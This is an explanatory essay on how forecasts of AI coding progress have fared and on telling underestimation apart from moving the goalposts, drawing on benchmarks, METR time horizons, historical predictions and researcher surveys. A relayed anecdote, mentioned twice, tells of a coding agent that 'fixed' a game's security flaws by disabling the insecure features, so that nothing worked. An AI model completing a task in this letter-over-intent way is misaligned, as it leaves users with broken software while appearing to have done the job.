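# Why people underestimate AI progress and move the goalposts, and how to test forecasts about AI coding

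## What counts as underestimating AI, and what counts as moving the goalposts?

Since AI research began, people have predicted which tasks machines will learn and when. Two complaints about these predictions are common. The first is that people, including experts, expect too little and are repeatedly surprised by the results. The second is that when a machine passes a test, people decide the test never mattered. These complaints are often made together, but they describe different mistakes. Software is a convenient place to study both because programmers have made many predictions about their own work and anyone can often check whether a program runs.

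Suppose that in 2022 a programmer predicts that no AI system will fix a bug in an unfamiliar codebase before 2030. A system does so several years early, and the programmer replies that fixing bugs was never real programming. The programmer underestimated AI by predicting too late a date, an error we can measure in years. The reply moves the goalposts because it changes what the result is taken to mean, which dates can't settle. People can easily underestimate AI without moving the goalposts. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published forecasts for that year. About a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative, and she did not change the standard for judging them.

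### Where AI coding stands

As of December 2026, coding agents (language models that read a project's files, write and run code, test the result and try again) can work on software for days at a stretch. In February, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described agents as reliable on some tasks of about half an hour. According to Anthropic's web page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's strongest public coding model now takes on loosely defined problems across several code repositories and can direct more than a thousand subordinate agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer had the model build a prototype operating system from an empty folder in eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop. Agents' ability remains very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*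 (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and at 25% of jobs writing the code that serves finished models to users.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and probabilities

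A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. HumanEval, an early benchmark for code, consists of 164 hand-written programming problems. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt in 2021. It finds that the early benchmarks have since become saturated, meaning that systems score so near the maximum that the benchmarks no longer tell them apart. SWE-bench Verified, which draws its problems from real bug reports in open-source projects, is nearly saturated too. Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, scored 95% on it, according to the company blog Noqta. Saturation is a limit of the benchmark and doesn't mean that a model can fix every bug. The same model scored 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

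METR responded to the problem of short-lived benchmarks by measuring AI ability in units of human time, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines the 50% version as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with an eight-hour horizon may finish such a task in a fraction of that time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure does not mean the model can run unattended for eight hours. The horizon also depends on the success rate, so a figure quoted without one is incomplete. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026, the horizon was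 about sixteen hours at 50% success, the figure that Marcus discusses in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and about four hours at 80%, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

Forecasts need similar care, because a single early arrival refutes a flat statement such as "not before 2030". The programmer could instead have given a 10% chance by the end of 2025, 50% by the end of 2030 and 90% by the end of 2040. The end of 2030 is then the median, the date with even odds on either side. The span from the end of 2025 to the end of 2040 is an 80% interval, since the programmer puts 10% on something earlier and 10% on something later (or never). If a system fixes the bug in 2027, the median was about three years too late, but the programmer had allowed for that possibility. An arrival in 2023 would be stronger evidence against the forecast, though the programmer had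 still given a chance of up to 10% to an arrival that early.

Outcomes can be uncertain too. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A forecast of eight hours looks too low against the 12-hour estimate, but it may have been too high, because the interval includes values below eight.

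### Three things people forecast

People can disagree about whether AI has beaten expectations because they forecast different things. One person may have forecast a benchmark score, such as whether a system would pass 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Another may have forecast the ability to do a real task, such as fixing a bug that a company's customers complained about that morning. A third may have forecast the effect on work, such as whether the company would then ship more software or employ fewer people to write it.

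Benchmark tasks are tidier than the real work they represent. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the differences: a computer scores every task automatically, no other agents are involved, and few tasks involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. Naam, a critic of forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, used data that Google and OpenAI have released about their own staff's use of AI to estimate how long a real task agents could handle with 80% success. He calculates about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, whereas estimates extrapolated from benchmark results were 41 and 33 times as long. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, and someone who knows a project well may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by the full factor of ten, the benchmark-based estimates are still three or four times as long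 as Naam's. A forecast can therefore fit the benchmark well and still predict much faster progress on real work than actually occurs.

Whether an AI "did the task" depends partly on whether successes with human help count. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which shares its main title with a later report from the company, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Forecasters who count assisted successes will therefore draw different conclusions about past progress from the same logs than those who don't. Success is even harder to count on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR had models design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although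 METR's rating of the best attempts rose over a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Studies have found different effects of AI on programmers' work. Michels and colleagues compare field experiments in which programmers using AI finished 26% more tasks per week with a randomised trial, run by METR with the tools of early 2025, in which experienced developers using AI took 19% longer. They conjecture that AI saves time when programmers write something new, but that the advantage shrinks or becomes a loss in old, established projects. They add that no study in their collection was designed to test this. One person's speed-up also doesn't translate directly into the same speed-up for a company. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, where employees had guessed in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to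 12 times faster. Partly for this reason, METR regarded the guesses as very weak evidence. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The same person can therefore expect too much progress on one measure and too little on another. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found some reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's figure for GPT-5, released that month, was about two hours and 17 minutes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that for 2026 Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and contrasts this with METR's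 estimate of roughly double at Anthropic. The comparison is loose, because Greenblatt had entertained the faster scenario for 2025 without necessarily forecasting it, and the top of his later range touches the bottom of METR's. Even so, neither "Greenblatt underestimates AI" nor "Greenblatt overestimates AI" is a good description.

### Underestimation as a pattern of errors

To call someone an underestimator is to make a claim about many forecasts. Write *M* for the median date that a forecaster gives for a milestone and *A* for the date on which it arrives. The signed error is

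*e* = *M* − *A*

which is positive when AI comes sooner than expected and negative when it comes later. For a benchmark score or a time horizon one subtracts the forecast from the outcome instead, so that a positive error again means more progress than expected. Underestimation is a systematic lean towards positive errors. The sign is essential here. A forecaster whose median is five years too late on one milestone and five years too early on another misses by five years on average, but the signed errors cancel. That forecaster is inaccurate and does not underestimate.

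One milestone arriving earlier than forecast is little evidence that a forecaster underestimates AI progress. Even if the forecaster's median dates are sound, about half of all milestones will arrive before them, and one in ten will arrive before the early end of an 80% interval. Nine or more out of ten milestones arriving before their median dates would be much stronger evidence. If the medians were sound and the milestones independent, the probability of that would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

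Independence is a large assumption, though. A single advance in training methods can bring forward bug fixing, code translation and test writing together, so ten surprises on questions about those skills may be one surprise counted ten times. Looking only at the milestones that have already arrived also distorts the tally. If ten milestones each have a median of 2030 and four have arrived by the end of 2026, all four are early, because none could have arrived late yet. A fair test compares those four arrivals with the number that the forecaster's own probabilities implied by that date. If the forecaster gave each milestone a 40% chance of arriving by then, the expected number was also four.

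### Three conditions for moving the goalposts

Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes the usual accusation that people move the goalposts. Chess was treated as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then it counted for less. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, by conversing so that judges could not reliably tell it from a person, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines reach an ability once thought uniquely human. This tendency, called the AI effect, may well be real. But the "we" in the title covers several generations of people who never agreed on a test, so someone who is unimpressed by computer chess today has not necessarily changed their own standard.

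It is fair to accuse someone of moving the goalposts only if that specific person said in advance that passing a certain test would be enough to establish some conclusion, and an AI system then passed it. The person must also have refused to accept the conclusion, with no reason for this apart from the system having passed.

Many accusations of moving the goalposts fail because the speaker never said that passing the test would be sufficient. Someone who says "AI cannot even fix a simple bug" is treating bug fixing as something a competent programmer must be able to do, without claiming that anything that fixes bugs is a competent programmer. When an AI system does fix the bug, the speaker should admit that this argument against it has failed, but doesn't have to conclude that the system is a competent programmer.

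People can also honestly disagree about whether a system has met a test. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, relays an account from a team that builds a game almost entirely with coding agents. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. The agent switched off the insecure features, and everything stopped working. This removed the flaws in a literal sense, but someone who had named "AI will fix the flaws in a security review" as a test could fairly refuse to count it. When money depends on the answer, the parties may appoint a judge. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence.

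The requirement that a reason be independent is the hardest to apply. A reason is independent if it would carry the same weight had the result gone the other way. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, responded to the sixteen-hour figure for Mythos by objecting that 50% success is a low bar, that the tasks cover only software, and that a software engineer's real job may involve projects lasting months or years. Each objection would have applied equally to a model with a ten-minute horizon, and Marcus had published criticisms of the measure a year earlier. His post also doesn't withdraw any earlier promise to be convinced by sixteen hours. He is therefore not moving the goalposts, though he may be underrating what the models can do. METR's reply to the objection about 50% success is that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar.

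METR has changed its own test for this kind of reason. Its old tasks had become too easy to measure the best models. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a set that included much longer and more open-ended ones. METR gave its warning before it replaced the old tasks, and it did not retract any model's earlier score.

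Whether the programmer moved the goalposts depends on what else they said in 2022, which the story left out. If they said that fixing a bug in unfamiliar code is real programming, and that a system able to do it could program, then their reply abandons a test they had set and moves the goalposts. If they only predicted a date, the reply is a new opinion about what programming is. That opinion may be bad, but their recorded error is the predicted date.

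## What did people predict about automating programming before 2016?

In 1954 many programmers believed that no machine could do their job well. Almost all of them wrote in machine language or assembly language, spelling out every operation of one particular computer. John Backus, a programmer at IBM, had just proposed a compiler for the company's new 704 computer. The compiler would translate a more readable notation, close to algebra, into the machine's own operations. IBM released it as Fortran in April 1957.

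### Could a compiler match a programmer?

Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, explains why programmers strongly doubted automatic programming. The automatic systems they had tried slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Some promoters had also advertised their systems as having an almost human understanding of what the user wanted, when they were clumsy and hard to use. Computers before the IBM 704 had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions and very large or small numbers), so they spent most of their time on it and nobody noticed inefficiency elsewhere. The 704 did this arithmetic ten times faster, which would make any inefficiency in compiled code noticeable. Backus's team feared that customers would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

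In November 1954 the team developing Fortran predicted that programs written in it would run about as fast as hand-written ones and that it would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging". The team told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. The prediction about speed came true. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus et al., 1957) describes a user who took four hours to write a program of 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 instructions. The user estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days and would not have made it appreciably faster. But programs still needed debugging (the same user's first run gave the wrong output), and the compiler took more than two years to finish. Fortran did better than customers had expected, and by autumn 1958 it was producing more than half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so IBM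 704 computers in use.

Backus names no individual doubter and quotes no dated forecast, so nobody can calculate how wrong the doubters were. He was also writing more than twenty years later about people he had proved wrong. He had already misremembered one part of Fortran's history. When he reread a letter from 1954, he found that he had for years misreported where the language's algebraic notation came from. But the question was open at the time, because Backus asked in a paper he co-wrote in May 1954 whether a machine could produce economical enough programs at a low enough cost.

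People at the time called this work "automatic programming", a phrase they had already used for simpler tools. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, cites a 1940s paper in which Saul Gorn asked whether automatic programming was feasible and concluded that it was. Gorn meant an assembler, which let a programmer write a short code such as CLA and have the machine punch the right holes in a paper tape. The phrase later covered Fortran, and then the search for languages more abstract than Fortran. Parnas concluded that it had always been "a euphemism" for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. Rich and Waters (1992), in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*, called the goal a moving target and noted that no one would still call an assembler or a compiler automatic programming.

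This change in meaning resembles the AI effect, but it isn't moving the goalposts, because nobody had promised to regard an assembler as a programmer. It does make old forecasts hard to score. Automatic programming as Gorn meant it had arrived by 1957, but thirty years later researchers wanted a different kind that did not yet exist.

### Promises that programmers would become unnecessary

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, predicted that the programmer's occupation was more likely to disappear than to become powerful, because computers would eventually program themselves. He gave no date. The occupation grew quickly over the next few years. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of computing work, reports that by 1967 observers counted at least 100,000 programmers in the United States and thought 50,000 more were needed immediately.

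Simon's dated forecasts did badly. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the champion. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) observes that some sixty years after the lecture, computing was still some distance from the future the two men had described. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, a forecast that AGIRecord's *simon-1965* lists as incorrect. If 1985 was his median date, his signed error is negative and already 41 years. For programming alone, the error is about 40 years if today's coding agents count as fulfilling the forecast, and still growing if they don't.

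Simon did not expect people to run out of work, however. In a 1960 essay about what companies would look like in 1985, he argued that people would keep the jobs at which they are relatively best, such as flexible problem-solving and work that combines eyes, hands and legs. Langlois (2002), who examined the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thought its predictions had held up remarkably well. Langlois also predicted that building machines with narrow skills would continue to make economic sense. That now looks doubtful, since companies sell the same general-purpose models for writing code and for many other tasks.

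In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a large ten-year AI programme to build parallel computers that worked by logical inference. Its planners hoped that people would talk to these machines in ordinary language and that the machines would take over some of the work of writing software. Engineers built working prototypes, but by 1992 neither hope had come true and cheaper conventional computers dominated the market.

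Other promises were right about what computers would eventually do but badly wrong about when. *Research on Automatic Program-Synthesis Systems*, an early project description from the research institute SRI, says it "seems inevitable" that computers will eventually design algorithms. It also says AI has advanced enough for work towards this to be fruitful, a claim that was decades too early.

### Why deciding what to build looked like the obstacle

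By the mid-1980s several software researchers thought they knew why the promises of automatic programming kept failing. In June 1985 Parnas resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He enclosed eight short essays with his letter, including one on automatic programming. Its advocates promised that a person would write a specification and the computer would find the program. Parnas argued that a specification that describes a method is already a program, so the user has merely changed languages. If it describes only the desired result, he wrote, the computer usually produces something "woefully inefficient". He also distrusted rule-based AI, which encodes experts' rules of thumb. Whenever he looked closely at such work, he found that the rules handled a few obvious cases and the rest had been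 left to future researchers.

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental, a distinction borrowed from Aristotle. The essential difficulty is working out an intricate set of data, algorithms and relationships that must fit together precisely. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as a clumsy language or a long wait for each test run. Brooks cited a common estimate that high-level languages had raised productivity at least fivefold, which they did by removing accidental difficulty.

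This puts a ceiling on what better tools can achieve. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of the total effort, removing all of it multiplies productivity by

1 / (1 − *a*)

A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks believed that essential work already took most of the time, which puts *a* below one half and the possible gain below twofold. He also didn't expect the essential work to get much easier. Large programs have few repeated parts, so their complexity grows faster than their size. They have to fit arbitrary rules and interfaces that other people designed, and customers don't know what they want until they try a version of it.

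Many people expected AI to provide the breakthrough, but Brooks disagreed. He thought speech recognition, for instance, would make little difference, because "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it". He had more hope for expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, which might teach beginners the habits of the best programmers. Computers could already generate programs for sorting and for solving some differential equations from a statement of the problem. Those problems have few parameters, many known solutions and explicit rules for choosing a solution. Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how the technique could extend to ordinary software.

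Rich and Waters (1988), in *Automatic programming*, attacked what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which anyone can write a brief requirement and get back an efficient program. In their 1992 overview's example of a cash machine, the brief requirement is that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount. A complete requirement would also have to settle the layout of every screen, protection against fraud inside the bank and the response to every possible failure of the communication lines. No one can write all of that down, so a programmer makes sensible assumptions and keeps talking to the client. An automatic programming system doing the same job would need to know about banking as well as programming, and a system for everybody would need to be an expert in every field.

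Rich and Waters concluded that researchers had to give up direct use by ordinary people, coverage of every field, or full automation. They gave up full automation and worked on the Programmer's Apprentice, an assistant for programmers. *Towards a Programmer's Apprentice (Again)*, which revisited the idea in 2015, describes such an assistant as impractical when it was first proposed. Rich and Waters expected ordinary users to become programmers, as spreadsheet users already had. Professionals would move on to harder problems, according to UT Austin's course notes on the 1988 article.

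### Forecasts with a deadline and forecasts without one

Parnas gave a time frame for only one of these claims. He said that he could not build the missile-defence software even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change this. The 20 years ended in 2005, and nobody had built such a system. His main reasons were that no one could test the software in a realistic nuclear attack beforehand, and no one would have time to repair it during a real one. Both problems remain whether people or coding agents write the code.

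Parnas's broader description of automatic programming has proved less accurate. AI agents now take a description of the desired result, choose a method and write the program in an ordinary programming language, and these programs are efficient enough for people to use at work. But his firmest doubts were only about systems with little computing capacity and strict deadlines for each calculation.

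Brooks's main claim also covered only the decade ending in 1996. He wrote that no single development in technology or management promised even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within that time. In 1995 he thought the prediction was safe, and nobody has established a tenfold gain from any one invention of that period. Coding agents came long after 1996, so they cannot refute the prediction. Brooks did expect steady work on many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain.

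Brooks also made some predictions with no time limit, such as that we cannot expect "ever" to see software make twofold gains every two years, as computer hardware had. METR's time horizons have grown much faster than that, but they don't measure the productivity of software development or the quality of what it produces, which were his subject. The field experiments on programmers using AI are closer to it, and they found gains far short of a doubling. We can't infer from them, though, how much the agents of late 2026 would add.

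The ceiling of 1 / (1 − *a*) is still arithmetically correct, but it applies only to tools that leave all the essential work to people. An agent that works out a design for a loosely defined problem does some of that work itself. Brooks's statement that he could hardly imagine general program generation accurately reflected the state of knowledge in 1986, but it was weak evidence that nobody would ever find a way.

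In 1992, Rich and Waters mostly described the AI of their day. They wrote, correctly, that it was far from being able to converse in natural language, and that there was "no hint" of a system with expertise in every field. Language models have since largely overcome both obstacles. Their account of what automatic programming would require has held up better. They argued that a system would need to avoid satisfying the letter of a request while missing its spirit, as the agent in Willison's story did when it "fixed" a game's security flaws by switching off the insecure features. They also predicted that future systems would be more like vacuum cleaners, which save labour but need someone to push them, than like self-cleaning ovens. That comparison still holds for long tasks, since even OpenAI's agents often need human help to finish them.

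### Odds for developers and programmers

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated the probability of computerisation for 702 American occupations, including 4.2% for developers of applications, 13% for developers of systems software and 48% for computer programmers. The official job classification they used separates developers, who design software, from programmers, who mainly turn designs into code. The gap between the figures therefore roughly matches Brooks's division between deciding what to say and saying it.

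Frey and Osborne, together with a group of machine-learning researchers, first marked the 70 occupations they felt most confident about as 1 or 0. An occupation received a 1 only if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could perform all of its tasks, given enough data. The 70 included none of the three software occupations, so those three figures were not direct expert estimates like the ones in the surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016.

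Frey and Osborne then took nine ratings of every occupation from O\*NET, a US government database. These included ratings for originality, negotiation, finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces, which they took as signs of work that is hard to automate. They trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the 70 marks from the ratings, then used it to calculate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations.

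To check the model, the researchers repeatedly trained it on half of the occupations they had marked and tested it on the other half. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This means the model reproduced the researchers' own opinions well, but it doesn't show that those opinions were right about the future. None of the nine ratings measured anything specific to programming. The 4.2% means, roughly, that application developers had ratings like those of the jobs the researchers had marked as safe.

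Frey and Osborne were also vague about the period. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in jobs requiring creative or social intelligence "over the next decade or two", which runs to 2033, but they put no date on the individual probabilities. They also set a demanding standard, marking an occupation as automatable only if every task in it could be automated. Software development does not meet that standard in 2026, when even OpenAI's agents, working alone, still fail at many research tasks that take a few hours. The low probabilities for developers have not been proved wrong so far, and full automation by 2033 would be only one surprising outcome.

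Frey and Osborne made a bolder prediction in their text than in their table. They wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", and they expected that large databases of code would eventually allow algorithms to learn to write programs from a person's specification. This is a fair description of how language models learned to code, written eight years before OpenAI's Codex, and it describes the general method that Brooks could not imagine. The 4.2% in their table is therefore not enough to prove that economists missed AI coding.

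### Did the failures justify caution?

By Brooks's count, people had been anticipating automatic programming for almost 40 years when he wrote in 1986. Suppose that a forecaster that year knew nothing except this record of failure. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace assumes that success has the same unknown chance every year. After *n* years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

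*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With *n* = 40, the rule gives about 20% for the following decade and about 49% for the 40 years to 2026. It is crude, because the answer depends on when one starts counting and leaves out everything people know about programming. Still, it shows that the failures were a good reason to doubt any promise of a breakthrough within ten years, but didn't justify predicting that one would never come.

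Expert systems and the Fifth Generation machines relied on rules or logic that people wrote by hand. Their disappointing results were much weaker evidence about programs that learn from large collections of code, so by 2013 a forecaster needed a new reason to doubt that approach.

Backus's customers had made the same kind of mistake in the 1950s. They had heard too many glowing descriptions of clumsy systems, so they didn't believe the claims about Fortran either, though Backus found that they had almost no specific criticisms. Their suspicion was reasonable in 1954, when, as he admits, the team promised fast programs based more on faith than on knowledge. But by the summer of 1956, United Aircraft was doing useful work with a partly finished version of the compiler. Most other IBM 704 customers still showed little interest until early 1957, when the full system began to produce programs.

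## How have numerical forecasts made since 2016 turned out?

Few predictions about automatic programming before 2016 had a date, and even fewer had a probability. Since then several groups have asked many people for both, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers. AI coding has usually beaten the median forecast. But two groups that followed AI closely expected too much of it in 2025, and forecasts about other subjects have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

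### Programming milestones in surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, whose survey of AI researchers Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). For the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), her team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The survey asked when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each person saw only a few tasks, so some of the dates are based on as few as 24 answers.

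Two of the tasks involved programming. In the first, a system had to write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. It would receive only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work. In the second, a system had to learn for itself how to sort lists much longer than any it had trained on. According to Levermore (2023), who scored the survey's forecasts, the researchers' median answers gave the Python task a 10% chance of being achieved by 2019, 50% by 2026 and 90% by 2036. They gave the sorting task a 50% chance by 2021.

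Levermore judged that AI could do both the Python and sorting tasks by February 2023. OpenAI's Codex was already writing short Python functions from descriptions in 2021, so the Python milestone arrived three to five years before its median date. We can't be more exact because nobody ran the test as the survey worded it, with the model working only from a definition and a few examples. A model that has read many copies of quicksort online has more than that to work from. The researchers had allowed for an early arrival, since the milestone came between their 10% and 50% dates. For the sorting task, Levermore gives only a single cut-off date, so we can't tell whether the median was early or late.

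The other 30 tasks give less reason to think the researchers underestimated progress. Their median forecasts placed eight of the 32 tasks within the period Levermore scored, and AI had achieved four of those. The four it had not achieved were winning at StarCraft from the screen alone, playing new Angry Birds levels better than any person, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. AI had also achieved six of the 24 tasks with later median dates, and most of those six involved language or code. Levermore estimated that the researchers' own probabilities implied about nine tasks achieved in total, and he counted ten.

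He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the task was done, 0 if it wasn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to come 1.5 times sooner. When Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the researchers knew something about which tasks were easier. His judgements were rough. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, he didn't count writing a good high-school essay as achieved, and he thought the true number of tasks achieved could be from 7 to 15.

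*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that drew 2,778 responses and added several harder programming tasks. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a website with secure payment integration from a set of specifications, and the same odds that it could download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) to improve its score on a chosen benchmark. They expected AI to be able to find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project within ten years, replicate a published machine-learning study in 12, and carry out and write up a new study in 19. In each case the system had to work without further human help.

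AI was probably able to fine-tune a language model earlier than forecast. According to the research group Epoch AI, one of the seven open-ended machine-learning problems in METR's RE-Bench benchmark is to fine-tune the early language model GPT-2. By the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on five of the seven problems, where 1 is the level of human experts. These problems come with starting code, so they are somewhat easier than the survey's task. Nobody has published a dated test of whether AI can build the payment website. But Claude Fable 5.2 has built a prototype operating system from an empty folder, so the website was very probably feasible by 2026, about two years before the median forecast.

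In October 2023, the researchers still placed the Python task in the future, eight months after Levermore had counted it as achieved, although they gave it the earliest date of all 39 tasks. Either they misjudged what AI could already do, or they read the questions very strictly. The survey also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common answer, given 91 times.

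Researchers' expectations for AI fell after 2016, however, before they rose. The 2025 journal version of the same paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares 18 tasks across the surveys and finds that for 15 of them, later respondents gave later dates than those of 2016. If the researchers of 2016 were too pessimistic about AI in general, those surveyed over the next several years were even more so. Between 2022 and 2023 the trend reversed, and dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks.

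AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), the team invited 19,874 people, analysed 1,580 responses and thought that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

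No one can score those dates yet, and they depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the same survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098, 56 years later for nearly the same event. In 2023, people asked to name a year for a given probability expected machines to surpass humans at every task in 17 years, while people asked for the probability by a given year expected it in 34. The distant dates are therefore much weaker evidence about what researchers believed than the dates for particular coding tasks.

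### Difficult problems and long tasks

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, gathers forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The institute also puts many of the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

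Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 33% forecast for 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

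This is a little less dramatic given the size of the benchmark, which contained only 15 problems, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the median expert in effect expected the best model to go from one problem to two within a year. That was clearly too low, but the 19-point gap between the forecast and the result amounts to three problems.

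Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, puts the best score on the same benchmark at 53% by the end of 2025 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On a set of 15 problems, that would be eight solved instead of five. A later model or a different set of problems could explain the difference, since the benchmark's operators change the set over time. By either figure, the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low before the year began. Todd's own forecast of 23% was also too low, though it was well above those of most of the panel.

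In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon, on METR's measure, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives four hours for the same model). The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two were less than half an hour above METR's figure with more than seven months of the year left.

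An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, so the experts expected time horizons to keep growing at roughly the same pace as from 2019 to 2025. Forecasts for longer tasks varied much more. The median expert expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

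Ajeya Cotra made a much bolder forecast for the same year, using the longer 50% time horizon, but she soon considered it too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) gives her reasoning from January. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

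Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours in February. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

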